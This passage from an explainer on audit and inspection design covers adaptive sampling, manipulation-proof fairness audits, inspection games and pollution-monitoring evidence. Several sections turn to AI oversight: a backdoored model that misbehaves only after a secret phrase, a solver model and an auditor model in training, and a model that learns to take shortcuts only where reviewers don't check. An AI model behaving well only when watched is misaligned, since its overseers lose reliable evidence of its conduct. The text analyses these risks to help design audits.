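Most models use more than one feature. A *linear classifier* adds up weighted features and approves a request if the total is high enough. Yan and Zhang use a separate binary search on each feature to find the point where the decision flips. They prove that, for two groups whose features follow bell-shaped distributions, an audit needs roughly the smaller of d and 1/ε² questions, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. With a permitted error of one percentage point, 1/ε² is 10,000, so the advantage over random sampling disappears at around 10,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

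They also prove a limit for other types of model. The *VC dimension* of a model type is the largest number of cases for which models of that type can produce every combination of yes and no answers. If this number is much larger than 1/ε², random sampling is close to the best possible method for at least one pairing of a population with a model of that type. Other models of the same type may still be easier to audit.

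### The classical theorems

Heinrich (2024), in *Randomized Complexity of Mean Computation and the Adaption Problem*, recounts a 1980 result about *linear problems*, such as estimating an average. If the set of possible inputs is convex and symmetric, a deterministic adaptive method can at best halve the worst-case error of a fixed plan with the same number of measurements. Convex means that any mixture of two possible inputs is also possible, and symmetric means that reversing all the signs of a possible input gives another possible input.

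The proof resembles the one for failures with no pattern. If every measurement is zero, the adaptive method follows a single list of measurements. If an input f gives only zeros on that list, so does −f. The method must then give the same answer for both, so its error on one of them is at least the size of f's true value. A fixed plan can use the same list. If two inputs give the same measurements under this plan, half the difference between them is a possible input that gives only zeros. The true values of the two inputs therefore differ by at most twice the adaptive method's worst error.

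Binary search doesn't contradict this theorem, because cutoff rules don't form a convex set. An equal mix of "approve below $50" and "approve below $100" half-approves a $75 request, so it isn't a cutoff rule.

Without symmetry, the known limits are much looser. *On the power of adaption and randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) showed that for any convex set, adaptivity and randomness together can reduce the error by a factor of order n^1.5 at most, where n is the number of measurements. *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, October 2026) lowered this limit to 27n, compared with a simple fixed method that makes 2n − 1 measurements. For n = 100 that still allows a factor of 2,700, so the theorem is more informative about how fast errors shrink in large studies than about an audit of 100 tasks.

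Randomised methods can gain from adaptivity even when the set is symmetric. According to the survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026), adaptivity never improves the rate at which a deterministic method's error shrinks, but it can improve a randomised method's rate by as much as a factor of n. Those results apply when each measurement can combine many values of the unknown input, whereas an auditor reads one case at a time.

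Heinrich's own result, on estimating the average of a large table, is closer to auditing because each measurement reveals one number. His method samples a few random values from each row to estimate how large that row's numbers are, then samples more from the rows with large numbers. With n measurements, this can reduce the error by a factor of about n^(1/4), or 10 when n is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gain requires a few rows to have much larger numbers than the rest. If every result is 0 or 1 and nothing else is known, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whether or not the sampling is adaptive. Neyman allocation can still reduce it by a constant factor.

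*Property testing* is a different problem, in which a tester looks at only a small part of a large object and has to decide whether the object has some property or is far from having it. In *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, Canonne and Gur (2017) summarise how much adaptivity can help.

| What the tester examines | Adaptive queries | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any property of yes-or-no functions | q | At most 2^q − 1 |
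| Networks with many connections | q | At most about q² |
| Whether a function depends on only k of its inputs | About k | About k^1.5 |
| Many properties of networks with few connections per point | A constant number | At least about √n |

The first limit comes from listing every query the adaptive tester might make. There is one possible first query, two possible second queries (one for each answer to the first) and four possible third queries. At most 1,023 fixed queries can therefore replace ten adaptive ones. *A Nearly-Quadratic Gap Between Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Property Testers* (Hurwitz, 2011) presents properties where the gap comes close to the limit in the second row. For some other properties, adaptivity doesn't help at all.

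In networks with few connections, a tester can use each answer to decide where to look next, whereas a fixed list of queries is unlikely to contain many connected points. Canonne and Gur constructed an extreme case in which the tester has to follow a chain of k addresses. A tester that can adapt k times needs roughly k queries, but one that can adapt only k − 1 times has to examine a constant fraction of the n entries. Adapting could help an auditor in the same way if a harmful transcript showed which earlier task the agent had copied a wrong account number from.

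### When the company can change its model after the audit

Yan and Zhang also consider a company that switches models after the audit. The auditor measures *demographic parity*, the difference between two groups' approval rates, and knows what type of model the company uses. The company may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, because the auditor could detect a changed answer by asking again. The audit is *manipulation-proof* if the difference in approval rates stays within ε of the auditor's estimate whichever model the company picks.

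A random sample can be accurate without being manipulation-proof. Suppose one group has 2,000 applicants and the auditor asks about a random 1,000 of them. The estimated approval rate will be within a few points of the truth. But if the model type allows any combination of decisions, the company can then change its decisions on the other 1,000 and move the group's approval rate by up to 50 points.

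To prevent this, the auditor has to ask questions that rule out models with very different gaps. Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic way to choose them, but it is too hard to compute for large sets of models. Their practical version works like this:

1. Guess a model that fits the answers so far.
2. Look for two models that agree with the guess on every question chosen for this round but have gaps as different as possible.
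3. Add questions on which at least one of the two disagrees with the guess. Repeat step 2 until the two gaps differ by at most 2ε.
4. Ask the company these questions. If every answer matches the guess, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

They tested the method with simple linear models on two datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of school students, using budgets of 20 to 120 questions. At every budget, the method left the company less room to change the gap than random sampling or a standard active-learning method did. For ordinary accuracy, one of the two adaptive methods generally beat random sampling, but which one depended on the budget.

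This advantage disappears if the company's model type is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a type that can produce any combination of decisions. They prove that the range of gaps open to the company after the audit is

2 − (share of the first group questioned + share of the second group questioned)

The range starts at 2 because the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Only the number of people questioned in each group affects the result, so no adaptive method can do better than choosing the same number of people from each group at random. As with failures that follow no pattern, one answer gives no information about the next. Questioning 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, and reducing the range to 0.1 would require questioning 95% of each group.

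Fixed quotas can still help. Suppose one group has 300 people and the other has 700, and the auditor can ask 100 questions. Proportional quotas leave a range of 1.8, while asking only about the smaller group leaves a range of 1.67.

Real model types are seldom that flexible, so Godinot and colleagues also studied a toy model that memorises decisions for some of 1,000 people and rejects everyone else. Once the model could memorise decisions for more than 70% of the people, the best possible audit with 100 questions was no better than a random one.

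They then measured the *capacity* of real models, meaning how well a model type can fit random labels. Capacity runs from 0, no better than chance, to 1, a perfect fit. They tried 500 settings across four model types, including linear models and decision trees, on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people. Each audit covered a random 10% of the people. Models with higher capacity left more room for manipulation, close to the maximum on two of the datasets. On the third, the defendants' data, no model had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker.

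The settings that predicted best on new data generally had fairly low capacity, so a company that only wanted accurate predictions would usually be easy to audit. But a company that wanted to evade an audit could choose the most manipulable settings and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy in nearly every case. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask a model questions. Regulators could have access to the model, or require companies to provide certificates that are easy to check.

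These experiments measured only random audits, so they don't show that adaptive audits fail on real models. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that choosing questions better could help with models of intermediate capacity. They also extend the theorem to models that can fit any audit set while staying accurate elsewhere, and conclude that random sampling is again unbeatable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the extension proves only that the company keeps some minimum amount of room, and an adaptive audit might come closer to that minimum than a random one.

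### What this means for language models

None of the tested models was a language model. A large language model can probably fit almost any set of recorded answers, so if the company can retrain it freely after the audit, those answers guarantee very little about how the retrained model answers other questions. This is equally true of adaptive and random audits. The auditor could ask the company to commit to a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files, which would expose a later change if the auditor can check the deployed copy. Hiding which questions come from the auditor would also make it harder for the company to preserve only the recorded answers.

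If the model stays the same, the auditor doesn't have to protect against every model the company could have built. Although a high-capacity model could have isolated, unrelated failures, language models tend to behave similarly on related inputs. An agent that misreads the refund policy in one conversation will probably misread it in others, so finding a harmful refund is a good reason to read more refund conversations. The adaptive audit of the hospital's AI system worked because errors were much more common in some categories than in others.

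Related cases usually behave similarly, but there are exceptions. Someone could train a model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, and then clean results on similar conversations without the phrase would be no reassurance. An auditor can use this similarity to decide where to look, but shouldn't count it as proof about cases nobody checked.

### When to expect a gain

Clustered failures don't help an auditor who never finds the first one. Suppose all ten harmful tasks in 10,000 belong to a group of 100 similar tasks, but the auditor doesn't know that the group exists. The auditor reads tasks at random until a failure turns up, then reads only similar tasks. With 100 readings, this adaptive method finds about 0.5 failures on average, five times as many as uniform sampling. But the chance of finding any failure is just under 10% with either method, because the two methods are identical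 until the first failure turns up.

So an auditor should expect the largest gain from adaptive choice when the first useful signal is likely to come early. This can happen when failures are common, or when near misses are common and occur in the same places as failures. A good risk score can also help before there are any results.

The auditor can test for clustering using random samples from earlier audits. For each failure, the auditor finds its nearest neighbour, the most similar other task that experts reviewed, and checks whether that task failed too. If 1% of all tasks failed but 20% of the neighbours did, reading a task similar to a known failure is about 20 times as likely to find another failure as reading a random task. If only about 1% of the neighbours failed, the auditor has no reason to choose tasks by this measure of similarity instead of at random. Like the test of a risk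 score, this comparison needs a fair number of failures.

If the auditor already knows the pattern, a fixed plan may be enough, as with the evenly spaced refund tests. A fixed plan also lets several experts work at once, while an adaptive auditor must wait for results before choosing the next cases. Canonne and Gur point out that people may prefer fixed queries for this reason when each experiment takes hours, even if they need more queries. An auditor can compromise by choosing cases in a few large batches.

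## Auditees that know the allocation rule

The opponent in the five-failures example had to hide the failures somewhere, but contractors, taxpayers and companies can also choose not to cheat. When they know the rule, the auditor has to consider how they will respond to it.

### Inspection games

Game theorists call this problem an *inspection game* and have applied it to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a version in which the auditor first announces a strategy and commits to it, and the auditee then responds in whatever way benefits it most. The *Stackelberg solution* is the commitment that leaves the auditor best off given that response.

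*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that checks whether employees have misused their access to patient records. The hospital sets a punishment and the probability of checking each access. Employees may learn these probabilities by watching, or the hospital may publish them, so in the model employees know them. Like a good encryption method, an audit rule should work even when everyone knows it. The random draw stays secret, so an employee who knows that an access has a 10% chance of review still can't tell whether the hospital will review it.

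Suppose a contractor gains g by cheating on a task that nobody checks. If the auditor does check, the contractor loses the gain and pays a penalty F. With inspection probability p, the contractor's expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p) × g − p × F

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ g / (g + F)

Suppose a contractor handles one refund and one database edit in each round. Cheating gains 1 on the refund and 4 on the edit, and the penalty is 5 for either. The auditor needs to check the refund with probability 1/6 (about 17%) and the edit with probability 4/9 (about 44%). That takes 0.61 inspections per round on average. The table shows what happens if the auditor divides the same 0.61 inspections differently.

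| Chance of checking the refund / edit | Expected gain from cheating on the refund | Expected gain from cheating on the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 17% / 44% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% / 61% | 1 | −1.5 |
| 31% / 31% | −0.8 | 1.25 |

Spending the whole budget on the edit leaves the refund uninspected, and with an even split the edit is still worth cheating on. At the inspection probabilities in the top row, the contractor only breaks even by cheating, so a real auditor would inspect both slightly more often. Cheating on the edit gains the contractor four times as much as cheating on the refund, but deterring it takes only 2.7 times the inspection probability because the penalty is the same for both.

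The calculation assumes that contractors care only about average gains and losses, and that a check always exposes cheating. If reviewers recognised only half of the cheating, the auditor would have to double both probabilities.

Whether an auditee cheats also depends on how costly the honest alternative is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who needs a higher score and can either earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs another 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The break-even point is 20%. If the credential cost only 0.3, the break-even point would fall to 5%, so making honest work easier can replace some inspections.

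### Why higher penalties can mean fewer inspections

Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 would let the auditor deter cheating on the edit by checking 29% of the time instead of 44%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for an agency that audits benefit claims. If the total penalty for a false claim doubles, the agency can halve its audit rates without changing anyone's incentives.

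This works only if the auditor sticks to the announced rate. When all contractors behave, every inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the auditor is tempted to stop. But if contractors expect the auditor to stop, they will start cheating again. Without a binding commitment, the two sides can reach a *mixed equilibrium*, in which some contractors cheat, the auditor sometimes checks, and neither side would gain by changing.

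Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, work out this equilibrium for two AI models in training. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* model decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium,

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = solver's gain from a bad answer / solver's loss if the auditor catches it

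Suppose the auditor model gains 10 for each catch and loses 1 for each check, with no extra penalty for false alarms. The share of good answers is then 90%. If the solver gains 1 from each bad answer and loses 5 each time one is caught, the audit rate is 20%. Doubling the solver's loss to 10 halves the audit rate to 10%, but the share of good answers stays at 90%.

The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula for the share of good answers because that share depends on the auditor's incentive to check. If the penalty rises and the auditor keeps checking 20% of the time, the solver has a reason to give fewer bad answers. Checking is then no longer worthwhile for the auditor, who checks less until bad answers become worthwhile for the solver again. To get more good answers in this equilibrium, the designer has to change the auditor's incentives. For example, halving the cost of a check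 raises the share of good answers from 90% to 95%.

An adaptive rule that directs inspections to where failures have been found has the same weakness as an auditor who can't commit to future inspections. Suppose frequent inspections have stopped contractors from cheating on edits. The results for edits look clean, so the auditor follows the rule and moves inspections to refunds. A contractor who knows the rule can then tell when cheating on edits has become safe again. To prevent this, the auditor can set a minimum inspection probability for each task type and use earlier results only to allocate the rest of the budget.

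*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) compares committing first with letting offenders move first and then matching enforcement to the violations that occur. The better choice for the auditor depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

An auditor also shouldn't set an enormous penalty and hardly ever check, because audits sometimes accuse honest people and a larger penalty makes each mistake more harmful. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a firm that doesn't bear the harm from false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while society does better with milder penalties and more checking. The best audit may also leave some cheating in place, because the people with the least to lose are too expensive to deter.

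### Concentrating a budget that is too small

Suppose the contractors' auditor can make only 0.4 inspections per round on average, which isn't enough to deter cheating on both tasks. If the auditor uses them all on the edit, the expected gain from cheating is 0.4 on the edit and 1 on the refund. A contractor with time to cheat on only one task will choose the refund. This is a good result for the auditor if a bad edit does far more damage than a bad refund.

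Concentrating audits can also help when every group is equally likely to cheat. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, imagine taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false deduction and face a $1,000 penalty if audited. The tax agency can audit 6% of them. If it audits uniformly, the expected penalty is $60, so everyone cheats. If it announces a 12% audit rate for people whose surnames begin with A to M, and none for the rest, the expected penalty for the A to M half is $120 and they stop cheating. The other half would cheat under either policy, so the agency loses no deterrence by not auditing them.

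The agency could cover almost 60% of taxpayers instead of 50% on the same budget, because an audit rate just above 10% is enough to deter them.

In Lando and Shavell's general model, people gain different amounts from cheating. They look for the audit rate that achieves the most per inspector. If the budget can't cover everyone at that rate, the agency should apply it to as many people as possible and not audit the rest. With a larger budget, everyone should face some chance of an audit. Two different rates may still work better than one, but using more than two never helps.

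This doesn't contradict the minimax result for uniform sampling, which assumes that a single opponent places all the failures. Taxpayers decide separately, and they can't easily switch groups if the groups are based on surnames. If people can switch, such as by driving on a road without patrols, much of the advantage disappears. The agency must also tell people which group they are in. And if it can buy more audits at a constant price, it has no reason to concentrate them on one group, because auditing the second half of the population would be as worthwhile as auditing the first.

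### When to reveal where the checks are

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when police should tell drivers where they are. Suppose G officers each patrol one of Z miles of road, a driver gains V from speeding on a mile, and the fine is K, which is larger than V. If the locations are secret, the expected fine per mile is K × G / Z. Announcing the locations is better when

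K × G / Z < V < K

For example, take 100 miles of road, a gain of $30 per mile and a fine of $200.

| Officers | Expected fine per mile if secret | Miles without speeding if secret | Miles without speeding if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | $40 | 100 | 20 |

With ten officers, the police can do better by revealing only part of the plan. If they announce that all ten will be somewhere on a particular 66 miles, the expected fine there is $30.30 per mile, which is enough to stop speeding on all 66 miles. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar over the July 4 weekend in 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

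Secrecy can also bring in more money for a tax agency with few auditors. If the agency keeps its plans secret, it deters nobody but collects a penalty from everyone it audits. If it announced which deductions it would check, people would pay the tax due on those and owe no penalties, so it would collect less. An agency judged by the money it recovers therefore has a reason to prefer secrecy, even though more people cheat. An auditor paid for each failure found would have a similar reason to keep its plans secret.

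### Random crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses the same reasoning to explain why police sometimes target an arbitrary group. In its example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain of being checked, and 50 people commit a crime. If they instead announce that they will check the half of the population with brown eyes, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit a crime, even though eye colour has nothing to do with crime.

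Like Lando and Shavell, they find that two groups are always enough. They also find that a crackdown can't help if the number of people falls steadily as the gain from crime rises, so that most have little to gain. In that case, checking everyone at the same rate is best.

In practice, police can choose where to check by road and time instead of by personal characteristics. In the Belgian province of East Flanders, police announced which section of highway they would monitor and in which six-hour period, but not the direction or the exact position of the radar. They planned the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated the controls between roads. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that drivers on one major highway between 2000 and 2002 had a 24% to 30% chance of passing a radar check during an announced control, compared with 1% to 2% on days with no announcements.

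Crackdowns can also show how much crime an extra check would prevent. In the eye-colour example, a 51st check would let the police add one blue-eyed person to the group they always check. Since half of the blue-eyed people commit crimes, this would prevent half a crime on average. The police can estimate this by comparing crime rates in the two groups, without changing the budget. The comparison is fair only if they choose the groups without regard to who is likely to offend.

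A company could try this with its contractors by choosing a task type at random each month and announcing that it will check that type heavily. But if contractors can put off a shortcut until the next month, the crackdown may only delay the cheating.

### Extending control from one group to the next

Enforcers who are too busy to respond to every violation can get stuck with a high rate of violations. The expectation of a response discourages people from breaking a rule when violations are few, but this deterrent weakens when there are so many that most violators escape. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post by the crime-policy researcher Mark Kleiman, describes a way out that Kleiman and Beau Kilmer call *dynamic concentration*.

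Suppose it costs Al and Bob $10 each to obey a rule, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment, for an expected cost of $7.50. That is less than $10, so both break it. Now the authority announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al is then certain to pay $15 if he breaks the rule, so he obeys. The authority can then punish Bob if he breaks it, so Bob obeys too, and the authority doesn't have to punish anyone.

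The authority can in theory extend this list to any number of people, but in practice it would concentrate on a few offenders until they changed their behaviour, then use the time this freed to add more. Kleiman's longer report, *When Brute Force Fails*, argues that total punishment is smallest when penalties are either very lenient or very severe. Severe penalties leave few people to punish, while moderate ones can lead to many violations and many punishments.

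The example assumes that the authority sees every violation and lacks only the capacity to punish. But an auditor with 100 readings has to use one to confirm that Al behaved, which leaves one fewer for checking Bob. The method may suit a company whose automated monitor raises more alarms than its staff can investigate. The company could announce which alarms its staff will always investigate first, then add to the list as those alarms become rarer.

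Police have tried programmes built on similar ideas. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review, found 24 studies, 23 of them from the United States. They suggest an overall reduction in crime, with the largest effects in programmes aimed at gangs. But none of the studies was a randomised trial, so other causes are hard to rule out.

### Adapting to what auditees report

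An auditor could also wait to see what people claim before deciding whom to audit. Das and colleagues study this for an agency that pays benefits. The agency can announce an audit rate for each kind of claim in advance, or a formula that sets the rates after everyone has made a claim. They prove that the formula gives no advantage, even if applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency.

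In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1 and a high claim pays 2, but someone who falsely makes a high claim loses 4 if the agency audits it. At an audit rate of p, lying pays 2 − 4p on average and an honest low claim pays 1, so any rate above 25% stops the lying. Suppose the agency knows that half the applicants qualify for the higher benefit but sees 80% claiming it. Under an adaptive formula, it could respond by auditing everyone. This threat can at best make applicants honest, which a fixed rate just above 25% would already have done.

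Applicants respond only to their own chance of an audit, so the agency could have announced the formula's final audit rates from the start. The proof assumes that the agency knows how many people truly qualify for each benefit, that each audit costs a fixed amount, that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than benefits, and that no single applicant can noticeably change the totals.

The agency in this model adapts to the claims before it has audited anyone, so this theorem doesn't show that learning from audits is useless. When Das and colleagues drop the assumption that the agency knows the population, they give it a method that learns good audit rates over repeated rounds.

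They also consider an agency with a fixed budget, which can face the same problem as Al and Bob's authority. In the example above, if everyone is honest, half the applicants make a high claim and the agency has to audit just over a quarter of those, or just over 12.5% of all applicants. If everyone makes a high claim, it has to audit just over 25% of all applicants. An agency that can audit 20% could therefore end up with everyone honest or with everyone who doesn't qualify lying, depending on what applicants expect the others to do.

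### Misreporting between audits

Repeated audits let an auditee plan around the schedule. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a statistic every six months for six years, as large online platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act. An audit reveals the true value. In one version, the company adds five percentage points to every report. In another, it knows the schedule, so it reports honestly in audited rounds and adds five points in the others.

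One of the regulator's several possible policies, suspicion-based escalation, starts with only two scheduled audits. If either reveals a suspicious gap, the regulator audits every round from then on. The table shows how many of the 12 reports are false and go unaudited.

| Audit policy | Company inflates every report | Company inflates only unaudited reports |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | 11 | 11 |
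| Every third round | 8 | 8 |
| Suspicion-based escalation | 4 | 10 |

All three policies detect the company that inflates every report, and escalation limits the damage most. None detects the company that knows the schedule. Against that company, escalation does worse than auditing every third round, because the two scheduled audits find nothing wrong, so they don't trigger the extra audits.

If the regulator keeps a random schedule private, a company can no longer be sure of escaping detection this way. When the regulator audited four random rounds without revealing which, it detected misreporting in all 30 simulated runs, whether the company inflated every report or guessed four audit rounds and reported honestly only in those. A guessing company would escape only if it got all four rounds right, a chance of 1 in 495.

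A more careful company could improve its odds by inflating just one report, which gives it a two-in-three chance of avoiding an audit that round. By the deterrence formula, this is worthwhile unless the penalty is at least twice the gain. The benchmark sets no gains or penalties, so it can't show which strategy a real company would choose.

A regulator can commit to an audit schedule while keeping it private. It can publish the probabilities, draw the schedule in advance, and then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. When the regulator later reveals the schedule, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it hasn't changed.

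Companies can also evade an audit by reporting on fewer people. The simulated regulator ignores differences small enough to be due to chance. When the true value is near 50%, it ignores differences of up to about 3.1 points for a report covering 1,000 people and 9.8 points for one covering 100. A company that adds five points to its reported value can therefore pass every audit if it cuts the sample to 100. A minimum sample size exposes this at the first scheduled audit, though it would also flag honest companies with few people to report on.

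### Proposals for AI oversight

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes overseeing AI with *security games*, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a random pattern of protection and an attacker who has studied the pattern chooses a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to plan patrols and other security measures.

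The paper suggests three uses:

- **Training:** Some of the people paid to rate a model's answers may submit false ratings to change its behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1% to 5% of such data can have a meaningful effect. A developer could recheck ratings at random, with a higher chance for those that influence the model most.
- **Evaluation:** A developer has to divide human and AI reviewers between subjects. Coding mistakes may be more common, while medical mistakes may be rarer but more harmful.
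- **Deployment:** A company has to decide which models to use for which tasks, given that they differ in cost and reliability and that attackers may look for the weakest combination.

The game fits the training case best. A dishonest rater chooses what to corrupt, can learn which ratings the developer tends to recheck, and has pay to lose. In the other two cases, the "attacker" may only represent uncertainty about where the model will fail. Announcing an inspection doesn't make such failures rarer, so the deterrence formula doesn't apply to them. Planning for a hostile opponent would then mean planning for the worst case, which could spend too much of the budget on unlikely failures.

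Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs would be difficult to estimate. The developer would need to know how much harm each corrupted rating causes, even when raters work together and the data change over time. Errors in these estimates directly affect the inspection rates. In the contractor example, an auditor who thought the gain from a bad edit was 1 instead of 4 would check 17% of edits instead of 44%, and the contractor would still benefit from cheating.

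### Does a model respond like an auditee?

Kim and colleagues apply the game to people and institutions, not to the model. It may also fit the model, depending partly on whether the model is still in training.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of g when nobody checks it and −F when someone does, while an honest answer earns zero. On average, training will make the shortcut more common if the chance of a check is below g / (g + F), and less common if it is above. The formula therefore applies even if the model has no information about penalties. Agarwal and colleagues likewise say that a model has an "incentive" only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely.

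But a model in training changes gradually, rather than jumping to its best response as the contractor does. Agarwal and colleagues allow the gain from misbehaving to change over time too. They point out that training won't generally settle at the mixed equilibrium, so they use a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards, aiming for good answers with little auditing. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this reduced false answers to programming problems by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. The result supports adjusting rewards during training, but it doesn't show that a finished model would respond to the threat of an audit.

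A finished model has no obvious equivalent of the penalty. If an expert finds a bad refund among the agent's 10,000 tasks, the discovery alone doesn't change how the agent handles the next refund. The company has to retrain the model, change its instructions or restrict what it can do. An agent might behave differently if its instructions describe the audit, but the auditor would have to test that. Until then, it is safer to rely on the audit only to find failures, not to prevent them. The company is a more natural target for deterrence because it can lose customers or pay fines, and it decides how much to spend on making the agent safe.

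A model can also learn an allocation rule without anyone telling it. Suppose reviewers check only refunds above $100 during training. Training then penalizes shortcuts on larger refunds and rewards them on smaller ones, which can produce a model that behaves well only above $100. The model doesn't need to plan this or know that reviewers exist. Checking some small refunds at random would help only if the checks were frequent enough to make the average reward for a shortcut negative. With g = 1 and F = 5, checking 5% of small refunds would still leave an average reward of 0.7 per shortcut.

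## What happened when regulators targeted, randomised or scheduled inspections

Inspection games predict how auditees will respond to an audit rule. Pollution control provides unusually good evidence of their actual responses, because researchers can measure pollution without relying on the inspectors.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits, and its regulator can close a factory or cut off its electricity. But the regulator has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require, so officials choose which plants to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when extra inspections go to plants at random.

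With the regulator's help, researchers randomly split 960 plants into two groups of 480. Officials inspected the control plants as they saw fit, while the treatment plants also received randomly assigned inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, reports that each treatment plant was certain to get an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections. The officials who decided on punishments didn't know which group a plant was in.

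The researchers then took their own pollution readings at the plants. The table uses figures from their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) for plants that weren't treated in a parallel experiment on private auditors.

| Threshold | Control group's readings below it | Change with extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 points |
| 2 times the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 points |
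| 5 times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 points |
| 10 times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 points |

Compliance rose only slightly, and with a standard error of 2.1 points the increase could be due to chance. The share of readings above five times the limit hardly changed. A letter reminding plants of their obligations had no significant effect either.

Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials chose. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that the regulator often already knew about the worst polluters and typically reserves penalties for them. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to be penalised after another visit.

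### What the officials' choices were worth

The experiment added inspections but didn't let officials choose where they went. No group received extra inspections that officials could direct, so the experiment alone can't show how much the officials' judgment was worth. Duflo and colleagues estimated that with a model.

In the model, the regulator sees some of the differences in pollution between plants and misses the rest. The number of inspections a plant gets in a year is

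λ₂ × Φ((λ₁ + known characteristics + pollution signal) / ρ)

where Φ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. The estimate of λ₂, the most inspections any plant could get, is about 10. λ₁ and ρ determine how dirty a plant has to look before inspections rise, and how sharply they do. A plant runs its pollution-control equipment if that costs less than the penalties it expects to avoid, which depend on how often inspectors come.

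The model's estimates suggest that officials concentrated inspections on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. In the researchers' simulation, the officials' targeting reduced pollution three times as much as assigning the same number of inspections at random.

That threefold advantage is a model estimate, so it depends on assumptions about what plants expect and what it costs them to comply. The experiment directly measured the small rise in compliance under random inspections.

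The regulator's information was still poor. Only the pollution that officials can see should influence where they go, so the link between unexplained pollution and inspections can be used to estimate how much they know. Duflo and colleagues put the standard deviation of the visible part at 0.111 and of the hidden part at 0.866, on a logarithmic scale. When these are squared to give variances, the visible part is only about 1.6% of the total. That total excludes differences that the model explains by region, experimental group and whether a plant runs its equipment.

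A weak signal can still be valuable if it identifies the worst plants, because they face larger penalties and have more pollution to cut. In simulations, the best rule concentrated inspections most when the regulator had the least information. With better information, the rule spread inspections over more plants, including moderately dirty ones that could clean up cheaply.

The researchers also had more direct evidence that officials knew something about which plants polluted most. They kept their final readings secret from the regulator, then counted inspections of the control plants over the following year. Plants with readings above five times the limit got about 0.67 more inspections than compliant plants, compared with an average of 1.4 per plant. This relationship was just as strong after the researchers accounted for the regulator's own recent readings, so officials seem to have used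 information that a rule based on past test results would have missed.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Inspectors in Gujarat could visit plants unannounced, but many US air monitors ran on a published schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air, and a county that exceeds the limits faces costly restrictions. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch, so the EPA let some sites run only every sixth day. The agency's older estimates put the annual cost of a site at about $21,000 on that schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

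*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites that measured air quality one day in every six. The data covered 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day.

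An average gap of 1.6% means that the monitored days understate mean pollution by about 1.3%. But the gap was over 7% when the readings mattered most, after a month in which a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit. There was no gap when pollution was far below the limit.

Nothing in nature follows a six-day calendar, which already makes a strategic response the likeliest explanation. Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one:

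- Sites with daily monitors had no gap between the calendar's "on" and "off" days.
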